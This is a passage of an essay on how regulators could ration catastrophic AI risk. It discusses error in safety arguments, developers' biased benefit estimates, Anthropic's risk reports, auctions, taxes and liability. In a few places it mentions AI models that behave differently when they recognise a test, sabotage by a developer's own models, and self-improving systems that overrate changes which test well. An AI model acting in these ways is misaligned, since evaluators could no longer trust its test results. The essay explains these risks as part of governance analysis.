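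Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk estimate is moderate, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher, but that when the estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any other plausible figure is higher.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American weapon designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. If an AI safety argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and being wrong meant a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe a year, that possibility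 alone would use up a risk budget of 100 units.

Particle physics provides the closest precedent for estimates this low. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk they were estimating. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. It had used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake was harmless, but the people who approved the collider could not have known that.

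*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider mentioned much smaller probabilities, below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If there is any realistic chance that the argument behind such an estimate is wrong, it makes no practical difference whether the estimate is 1 in 10⁴⁰ or 1 in 10¹².

More decimal places therefore don't help, but a second argument can if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. In the example above, the risk would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way: any black holes would evaporate; if they didn't, they would probably be harmless for another reason; and if both arguments failed, the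 survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth.

Independence is harder to establish for AI because two evaluations of the same model may both fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A regulator could set a minimum risk estimate for each use, equal to the chance that the safety argument is wrong multiplied by the risk if it is wrong, though both numbers would be rough guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning might also be mistaken, but even someone who thought it 90 percent likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

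### When anyone can go ahead

So far we have considered one regulator choosing between many uses. A related problem arises when many developers judge the same project and any of them can go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, so the outcome depended on whoever was most optimistic.

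In their model, each of N developers wants to proceed only if the project is good for the world. The project's true value is V, and each developer's estimate has an independent error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one developer proceeds is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a harmful project is worth −1 and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then F(1) is 0.841, so a single developer would wrongly proceed 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

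The developer who goes ahead with a project will sincerely believe in it, even if its true value is negative. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this error for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. If a change has a true value of −1 and the test error has a standard deviation of 1, the changes that pass are overestimated by an average of 1.53, so they appear to be worth about 0.53. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who proceeds with a project worth −1.

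Developers can reduce the danger without a regulator by requiring an estimate well above zero before they proceed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right threshold if projects' true values are normally distributed around zero with the same spread as the errors. If there are two developers, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1, which cuts the chance that someone launches a project worth −1 from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time. But if only one of the four adopts the higher threshold, the chance of a bad launch falls only to 42 percent.

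This favours a single decision-maker, who would make the mistake 16 percent of the time in the same example. Giving every country a veto, however, could block good projects. If five regulators assessed a project whose true value was +1, and any of them could block it, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 58 percent.

The model probably exaggerates the problem for AI in one respect, because developers who read the same research and run similar tests will make similar errors. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more dangerous than one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conforming to the group. People who acted against the prevailing view have sometimes been right. This history is weaker evidence for AI risk than it might seem, since societies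 survived their earlier mistakes and could learn from them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that advanced AI development may be subject to the curse, with the least cautious developer determining the outcome. A race makes it harder for anyone to adopt the higher bar, because a developer that holds back may only let a less careful rival go first. The model assumes that developers make honest mistakes about the common good, but real developers also profit from going ahead, which gives them a reason to overestimate the benefits.

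## How far can developers be trusted to estimate their own benefits?

A developer that applies for a risk allowance usually knows its system better than anyone else does, but it also makes money if the application succeeds. Its estimate of the benefit may be too high because its staff sincerely believe a figure that suits them, or because they knowingly overstate it. Regulators need to distinguish the two because better evidence can correct an honest overestimate, whereas a developer that overstates on purpose will use any room for judgement in the evidence to keep the figure high.

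### Sincere bias

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which people's interests changed what they honestly believed. In one, 94 pairs of students read the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to settle.

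When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The students had no reason to lie, since their predictions were private and they were paid for accuracy. Those who already had a side seem to have read the evidence differently.

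Warning students about the bias did not help, because they expected only their opponents to have it. In a later experiment with 49 pairs, asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of negotiations that failed from 35 percent to 4 percent.

The subjects in these experiments were students bargaining over a few dollars, so the numbers can't be applied to an AI company. But the results do suggest that a developer's good faith is a weak safeguard. Its staff know which side they are on before they read any evidence, and many own shares. A regulator could at least require developers to include in every application the best case against their own benefit estimate.

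### What happened to large projects

The best-known evidence of deliberate overstatement comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by the same researchers, examined traffic forecasts for 210 projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts exceeded actual passenger numbers by an average of 106 percent.

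A rail project with both average errors would have appeared to offer about three times as much benefit per dollar as it delivered (2.06 × 1.45).

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the cost forecasters were lying. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters gain experience, but costs had been underestimated just as badly at the end of a 70-year period as at the beginning. The optimizer's curse weakens this inference. If officials fund the projects with the best forecasts, those projects will disappoint on average even when every forecaster is honest, and experience won't remove the effect unless forecasters correct for it.

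The traffic figures fit the accusation of deliberate exaggeration better than they fit optimism. Rail forecasts were biased upward, but actual road traffic averaged nearly 10 percent more than predicted. A general tendency to optimism should have inflated the road forecasts too. Rail promoters have more need of high passenger forecasts to win public money, which points to incentives but doesn't show whether any particular forecaster knew that a figure was false.

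An AI developer seeking a risk allowance is in much the same position as a rail promoter, except that the developer's estimates are harder to check. People can eventually compare a rail promoter's forecast with the number of passengers, but nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI system nearly caused, and few people measure its benefits.

### What Anthropic has to justify

Anthropic has gone further than most AI companies in committing to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company says whether it believes the benefits justify the identified risks and, if so, why.

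The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint members of its board. The policy sets no minimum ratio of benefit to risk and doesn't require anyone to quantify either.

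Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under this system. It claims three kinds of benefit from having a company like Anthropic at the frontier of AI. Such a company can put extra effort into valuable uses such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also inform governments and the public about what AI systems can do, with the credibility of a company that builds them.

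The report supports these claims with examples and a few figures. Nonprofits get discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures measure prices and activity, but don't show how many diseases the scientists understood better or how much sooner. The report gives no total for the benefits and concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

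Anthropic also describes its risks mostly in words. It rated the risk from sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. Words are not enough, because expected damage depends on the size of the probability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's later estimate that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, a one-in-a-million annual chance of the same event would mean roughly $20 million.

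If Anthropic's models added one such unit of risk, a gain of $2,000 per year for each of the 10,000 scientists would justify it. If the models added 100 units, each scientist would have to gain $200,000 per year. Either risk might be called "very low", since 100 units is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. Anthropic has many other users, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic passes the test. But a reader of the report can't tell whether it passes easily or barely.

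The February report is stricter than most claims of benefit in one respect, because it counts only what Anthropic adds to the AI industry as a whole. This leaves out most of what users would get from a competitor's model anyway. The report also concedes that Anthropic may speed up AI development elsewhere, and it describes this effect as hard to quantify and a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings.

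However, the determination is a single pass-or-fail judgment on the whole company, so it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether drug discovery or advertising software should get the next unit of risk.

### The August report

In February Anthropic wrote that it might have to rely more on the case for its benefits if the risks rose. By August it thought some of them had risen, and it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

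Anthropic's August list of benefits, as thezvi summarises it, includes delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, refusing to support certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, backing some safety laws, researching the character and welfare of its models, publishing information about risks, and working on beneficial uses. The summary includes no estimate of how large any of these benefits is. Anthropic again concluded that it passed a cost-benefit test. Thezvi responds, "They would think that," and sees some merit in several of the claims, but thinks the company cannot be objective about them.

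Most of the items describe restraint or safety work rather than cures or cheaper services. They are benefits mainly in comparison with what a less careful company would do in Anthropic's place. The size of such a benefit depends on a guess about what would otherwise happen, as it does when rivals each claim to make the world safer by staying ahead of the other.

The benefits are also much vaguer than the dangers. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the risk from novel biological weapons by multiplying the chances that a hostile group would try to make one, succeed and use it. Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as towards the high end and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. In thezvi's view, even the top of this 400-fold range may be too low. Still, a critic can dispute each step of the estimate, which nobody can do with a benefit like "backing some safety laws".

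### Judging a company by what it adds

Suppose that five developers offer models with similar knowledge of biology, and that a hostile group needs access to only one of them to attempt an attack that would kill a million people. With all five models available, the risk is 50 units, or 50 expected deaths a year. If one developer withdrew, the group could use another model, so the risk would fall by only 1 unit. The developer's legitimate users could switch too, so only 4 fewer lives would be saved each year. Each developer can truthfully claim that it saves four lives for each expected death it adds.

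If the five models together save 40 lives a year, the industry as a whole causes more deaths than it prevents, even though every developer has passed the test.

The weakness of marginal-risk analysis is that a company judges its own models by how much risk they add to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's policy limits this method. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its report must compare its models with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

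These rules make it harder for the company to use its competitors as an excuse, but the companies' risks still add up. Five companies with excellent boards could each approve a report correctly and together still produce the 50 units of risk.

A company can also misuse the method by using different baselines for risk and benefits. In the example, a developer might count only the 1 unit of risk that it adds but claim a fifth of the industry's benefits, or 8 lives, instead of the 4 that would be lost without it. Anthropic's February report avoids this error by counting only what the company adds to the industry's benefits.

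### Who checks the reports?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so "will effectively be grading its own homework". Until February 2026, Anthropic also implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund worry that losing this implied commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable, and may lead other companies to weaken their own commitments.

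Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version omits information essential for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the Trust did not request a review for the August report.

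Even a full external review might not test the claimed benefits. Anthropic asks reviewers to assess whether a report gives enough information about the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with its key claims and how the company could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could dispute a claimed benefit under these headings, but the review doesn't require anyone to estimate one.

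METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one part of the February report, the argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had shared additional unpublished material. This doesn't establish that the risk was high, but it does show that outsiders with access can find weaknesses that the company's own approval process let through.

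Anthropic later found a serious gap in its own safeguards. The Next Web reports that, for eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons did not cover the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models, producing around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also had Claude, its AI model, review a draft of the August report. Claude wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

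Publishing such failures counts in the company's favour, since an organisation trying only to look good could have kept quiet about most of them. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably for similar reasons. They point out that Risk Reports cover some models the company uses only internally, and that no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

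The strongest argument for dropping the pause promise also concerns honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive protections or stop once it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a reason not to declare this. Williams and Freund would rather a company admit that it may go ahead in a dangerous situation than keep a strict rule and argue that the rule doesn't apply.

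Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be true, but Anthropic also profits from the argument. A company looking for an excuse would argue the same thing as a sincere one, so this claim needs an outside judge more than most.

### The enzyme dispute

Scientific discoveries ought to be easier to credit than influence on an industry. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

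How much sooner people have the discovery because of Claude matters more to a regulator than whether the discovery is real. The same was true of the vaccine that older methods would eventually have produced. If nobody else would have made the discovery for ten years, Claude's contribution is 40 times as large as if the Copenhagen group would have published it three months later. The claim that an AI "helped discover" something would be true in both cases, so it doesn't show how large the contribution was.

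Like the students with the lawsuit file, a company and a rival research group can look at the same events and sincerely disagree about who contributed what. Dated notebooks and records of what the researchers told the model could settle much of the disagreement. But the developer holds the model's records, so a regulator that wants to credit discoveries needs the right to inspect them.

### Comparing forecasts with experience

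Flyvbjerg's main remedy is to start an estimate from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he describes a planned tram line in Edinburgh that was estimated to cost £320 million, including a reserve for overruns. Reviewers compared it with earlier rail projects and concluded that the funders would need to budget about £400 million to limit the chance of an overrun to 20 percent.

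An AI regulator could adjust developers' benefit estimates according to how similar products have performed against their makers' promises. If earlier diagnostic tools delivered on average a third of the health gains their makers promised, the regulator would divide the gains promised for a new one by three. If scheduling tools delivered two-thirds, it would divide by only 1.5, and the ranking of the two uses might change. The method needs a record of past promises and results, which hardly exists for AI, and the choice of comparison group is as open to dispute as the choice of a prior.

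Dividing developers' benefit estimates by a fixed number corrects for optimism better than for deliberate exaggeration. Once developers learn that the regulator divides by three, some will triple their estimates first, and those that keep reporting honestly will fall in the ranking.

Independent estimators remove the developer's control over the benefit estimate. They help only if the developer doesn't choose or pay them case by case, because an estimator who depends on repeat business has a reason to be generous. Anthropic's rules for reviewers address this danger by requiring that they must not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on AI companies for their income. A regulator could go further by assigning estimators at random and paying them from a fee on all applicants. It could also have them predict the benefit before they see the developer's figure, so that the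 figure doesn't influence their estimate.

An independent estimator would still know less than the developer about what the system can do, and one who relies on the developer's demonstrations may only repeat the developer's optimism. Auctions are another way to find out what developers privately believe, because they would make developers back their claims with money.

Comparing the benefits a developer promised with those it delivered has the best chance of correcting both optimism and deliberate exaggeration, as long as someone other than the developer measures the results. The comparison would also help the regulator build a prior. If a developer promised to save 300 lives a year and saved 100, the regulator would cut the developer's next estimate by two-thirds. This would help optimistic developers learn from their mistakes and make deliberate exaggeration less worthwhile over time.

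Anthropic already compares some promises with results. Its policy requires its reports to review changes in its safety practices and missed safety goals, and the August report corrected a risk rating from February. The policy does not require a similar review of benefits. Next year, the company could report what the 10,000 scientists achieved with its tools and whether any competitor adopted the safety practices it claims to have made cheaper.

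Comparing estimated benefits with actual ones afterward can't deter exaggeration by a developer that expects its next model to make all later allowances irrelevant. The comparison also comes too late if the first allowance leads to a catastrophe.

### A required margin

A regulator could require benefits to exceed expected harm by a wide margin instead of correcting each estimate. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that AI developers should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A regulator could apply this principle by, for example, requiring the estimated benefit to be ten times the estimated harm.

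The previous section considered errors of one natural-log unit in both benefit and risk, which together put the estimated ratio off by a typical factor of about four. With errors of that size, the chance that a use passes depends on its true ratio of benefit to harm:

| True ratio | No margin | Threefold margin | Tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 87 percent | 64 percent | 31 percent |
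| 30 | 99 percent | 95 percent | 78 percent |

A tenfold margin stops nearly all the uses that do twice as much harm as good, but also more than two-thirds of those that do five times as much good as harm.

With evidence this poor, and ignoring any prior, a regulator who wants to be 95 percent confident that benefit exceeds harm needs an estimated ratio of about 10, so the tenfold figure is not arbitrary. If better evidence reduced the combined error to half a log unit, a ratio of 2.3 would be enough. Saunders's principle concerns the strength of the evidence, so fixing the confidence and letting the margin vary fits it more naturally. A developer that paid for a proper trial would then need a lower ratio than one that submitted a guess.

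One objection to requiring a tenfold margin of benefit over risk is that it would drive careful developers out of the market. Suppose a careful developer saves 50 lives a year and adds 10 expected deaths, while a careless competitor would save the same 50 lives and add 40. If only the careful developer observes the margin, it withdraws, its users move to the competitor, and expected deaths rise from 10 to 40. This is a good reason not to expect companies to adopt such a margin alone, but it doesn't justify a regulator letting both developers proceed.

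If the margin applied to everyone, both developers would fail it, and society would forgo a system that saves 50 lives for 10 expected deaths. A margin also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their benefits, just as Anthropic's old thresholds gave it a reason not to report that a model had crossed one. A developer that honestly estimates its benefit-to-risk ratio at 5 could pass by doubling its benefit estimate.

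When the total risk is capped, applying the same margin to every developer's ratio can't improve the ranking, because dividing every ratio by ten leaves the order unchanged. The margin affects only how much of the risk budget goes unused. In the example, a regulator with room for only one of the two developers will choose the careful one, at 5 lives saved per expected death, over the one at 1.25. To do so, the regulator needs estimates of both the lives saved and the expected deaths from someone who doesn't profit from the answer.

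## Could prices, auctions or liability find the best uses?

A regulator who distrusts developers' benefit estimates could make developers pay for risk. Exaggerating a benefit on a form costs a developer nothing, but overpaying for a risk allowance loses it money. If developers bid what risk is worth to them, the allowances will go to the uses they value most, without the regulator having to rank those uses.

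### How trading and auctions work

Montgomery's tradable pollution licences meet a cap at the lowest cost even if the regulator doesn't know any firm's costs. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) gives the example of two factories that may each emit 50 units of carbon dioxide. The factory that can cut emissions more cheaply sells licences to the other until cutting one more unit would cost both the same, for example when it emits 25 units and the other emits 75.

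Developers could trade risk allowances in the same way. In the earlier example, the best division of 14 units was 9 for vaccine design, 4 for outbreak forecasting and 1 for hospital scheduling. Suppose one developer serves each use, the regulator gives each developer 4.67 units, and health agencies pay $10 million for every life saved, so that profit equals benefit. The price then settles at $50 million per unit. The vaccine developer buys about 4.3 units, mostly from the scheduling developer, and the three reach the best division even though the regulator knew only the total.

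An auction can do the same job. In a uniform-price auction every winner pays the same price per unit, here the highest losing bid. Suppose the regulator offers 6 units, and three companies bid what each successive unit is worth to them, in millions of dollars:

| Bidder | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Coding assistant | 80 | 40 | 20 |
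| Logistics | 35 | 10 | 5 |

The six highest bids win, so the drug company gets three units, the coding company two and the logistics company one. Each winner pays the highest losing bid, $20 million, for each unit. The units are worth $345 million to the winners, compared with $325 million if each company had received two. No transfer could raise the total, because no company values another unit at more than $20 million or the last unit it holds at less than $30 million.

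But bidding honestly isn't always most profitable. The drug company pays 60 for units worth 190, a gain of 130. If it didn't bid for a third unit, the coding company would win that unit with its bid of 20, and the highest losing bid would fall to 10. The drug company would then pay 20 for units worth 160 and gain 140, but the third unit would go to a company that values it less. This problem is smaller when there are many bidders, and Weisbach lists a deep market among the conditions for successful trading, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

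### Profit and benefit

Suppose a non-profit laboratory joins the auction with a vaccine project that would save 50 lives with one unit of risk. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $500 million. But the laboratory plans to sell the vaccine at cost and can bid only $5 million, so it gets nothing. The logistics company wins a unit with a bid of $35 million, even if most of its profit would come from taking customers from its rivals. A dominant company might also buy allowances it has no use for, just to keep them from a competitor.

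Bids are a better guide to social benefit in pollution markets than they would be in a market for AI risk. A factory's bid for a pollution permit mainly reflects what it would otherwise spend on filters or cleaner fuel, which is a cost to society as well as to the factory. A bid for an AI risk allowance would reflect the profit from using the system, which can be far above or far below the benefit to everyone else.

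A government could close the gap by paying the laboratory $10 million for each life it saves, which would let the laboratory outbid everyone. Someone would then have to estimate the number of lives saved, and a market was attractive because it seemed to avoid such estimates. Still, counting lives saved afterwards is easier than predicting them, and a laboratory that is too optimistic loses its own money. This would work better for a vaccine than for a diffuse benefit such as faster scientific research.

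### Nobody can meter a unit of risk

Carbon dioxide suits trading partly because regulators can measure it fairly easily. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack can only be estimated, so a developer would need allowances to cover its estimated risk, and an auction would favour whichever developer had the lowest estimate.

Suppose two developers would each earn $60 million from a use that actually adds 3 units of risk. One estimates the risk correctly, so it needs three allowances and can pay up to $20 million for each. The other thinks its use adds only 1 unit, so it can pay up to $60 million for the single allowance it needs. The second developer outbids the first and adds 3 units of risk with an allowance for only 1. Independent assessors would reduce these errors but wouldn't remove the optimizer's curse.

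Recent proposals instead suggest trading things that people can count. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes *AI 2040*'s scheme for robots and computing power, in which countries cap production, auction freely tradable permits, and pay citizens the revenue as a dividend. The paper likens this to a tax on capital that is harder to evade, because companies have to pay before they build.

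The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that production could grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots, and each robot's permit would cost about $200,000. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, since countries would have to agree on what counts as a robot and how to divide the total between the United States and China. The podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the planners give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

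Permits like these could slow the whole industry, but they wouldn't steer risk to the best uses, because a permit covers a chip used for any purpose. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a market, but to make AI more efficient and so more accessible and sustainable, not to limit catastrophic risk.

### Taxes on AI

A regulator could also charge for risk directly and let developers decide how much to take. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others without paying for them. They consider estimates of its probability and expected harm inherently speculative, and suggest that governments might tax the unusually high profits of the largest developers instead. They acknowledge that this tax doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones or put a price on additional harm.

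Suppose a developer can release a safer version of a product that earns $80 million in profit and adds 1 unit of risk, or a riskier version that earns $100 million and adds 10 units. A 50 percent tax on profits leaves $40 million from the safer version and $50 million from the riskier one, so the developer still prefers the riskier one. A charge of $10 million per unit of risk leaves $70 million from the safer version and nothing from the riskier one.

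Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks. That would tie the tax more closely to risk, but they warn that firms might meet the benchmarks without reducing the risk much.

### When a cap is better than a tax

If a regulator knew every benefit and every harm, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which works better when the regulator is unsure of producers' costs and has to live with its choice for a while. For AI, the cost of reducing risk is the benefit that society gives up. Let b be the amount by which the marginal benefit falls with each extra unit of risk, and d the amount by which the marginal damage rises. If the regulator's error about the marginal benefit has variance σ², the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

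σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

A cap is therefore better when damage rises more steeply than benefit falls.

Suppose the regulator's best guess is that society should accept 100 units of risk, because at that point one more unit would add $50 million of benefit and $50 million of damage. The marginal benefit falls by $1 million with each unit, and the regulator's estimate of it is equally likely to be $8 million too high or too low. A tax of $50 million per unit then leads developers to take either 92 or 108 units, whereas a cap holds them to 100. The expected losses, compared with perfect knowledge, are:

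| Marginal damage | Loss with a tax | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | $32 million |
| Rises by $3 million with each unit | $72 million | $8 million |

If each extra unit of risk does the same damage, developers who respond to the tax always choose the right total. But if the damage from each extra unit rises steeply, the right total hardly changes when the benefit differs from what was expected. If the benefit turns out higher, society should accept 102 units, so a cap of 100 is nearly right, but developers would choose 108 under the tax, which is far too many.

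Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a fixed number of planes would be inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster.

Each added unit of risk can add the same expected damage even when the harm would be catastrophic. The hundredth unit of risk of a million-death attack adds one expected death, just as the first did. If regulators could tax risk directly, a tax might work as well as a cap or better. In practice they would have to tax something like computing power, and the danger could jump once models pass a certain level of ability. A tax set slightly too low could then let developers pass that level, so a cap would be safer.

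A tax is also risky if the marginal benefit barely falls as a use expands, which is plausible for software that costs little to copy. If every unit of risk yields a profit of $11 million, a tax of $10 million per unit will not restrain developers at all, and a tax of $12 million will stop them entirely. Weitzman suspected that planners would often prefer quantity limits to taxes because limits are better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

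He also found that when there are many producers with independent costs, prices do better than fixed quotas for each producer, because a single price shifts production to those with the lowest costs. Tradable allowances also give developers a single price, so they keep much of this advantage while the cap fixes the total.

Countries that choose separately may choose the wrong instrument. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the analysis to governments whose pollution crosses borders and finds that each does best by applying the original criterion to its own costs and benefits. A country that suffers only 4 percent of the worldwide damage, and counts only that share, would replace the slope of 3 in the example with 0.12. That is less than 1, so it would choose a tax, although a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

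### Liability as a price

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. A developer that expected to pay all of it would treat each unit of risk as a $10 million cost and would take only the risks that earned more than that per unit. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate the risk, because the developer would have a financial incentive to estimate it accurately.

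Negligence law puts a price on only part of the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The ruling gave tugboat owners a reason to buy radios but not to make fewer voyages, because an owner who has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen.

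In July 2026 an advocacy group published a model bill that would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises it. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months.

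Under the bill, victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective, and a developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would stay liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts businesses that use a model and voids contracts that would make them reimburse its developer, so they would pay for the risk only if the developer charged more for dangerous uses. The bill also excludes narrow tools, so it wouldn't cover a small model built only to design viruses, though other laws might.

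### Firms that cannot pay

No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so it has reason to count each unit of risk as a cost of only $100,000, one percent of the expected harm. It would refuse to spend $1 million on a precaution that removes one unit, even though the precaution would be worth $10 million to society. A start-up worth $1 billion would count each unit as only $1,000. Strict liability therefore deters the poorest companies least, and a rich company can exploit this by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

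The model bill lets victims recover full damages from any one of the developers that contributed to a model. This helps if one of them is rich, but even five companies worth $100 billion each could together cover only 5 percent of the harm.

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for the risk of losses larger than it could bear itself. If the law required $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be $1 million per unit of risk, ten times the price the $100 billion company would otherwise put on it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurers would also assess AI risks more accurately and encourage precautions, as they do in cybersecurity. It adds that such a market still needs legal and scientific advances. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that one failure could cause more harm than any insurer could absorb, and its summary of the bill doesn't mention compulsory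 insurance.

Nuclear power in the United States has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The Act helps victims get compensation quickly, but its cap doesn't limit the harm. Kierans and colleagues think similar caps could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. However, a cap of $20 billion would cut the price of a million-death attack to $20,000 per unit, so controlling the risk would depend almost entirely on those standards.

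### Why competition doesn't sort risk by benefit

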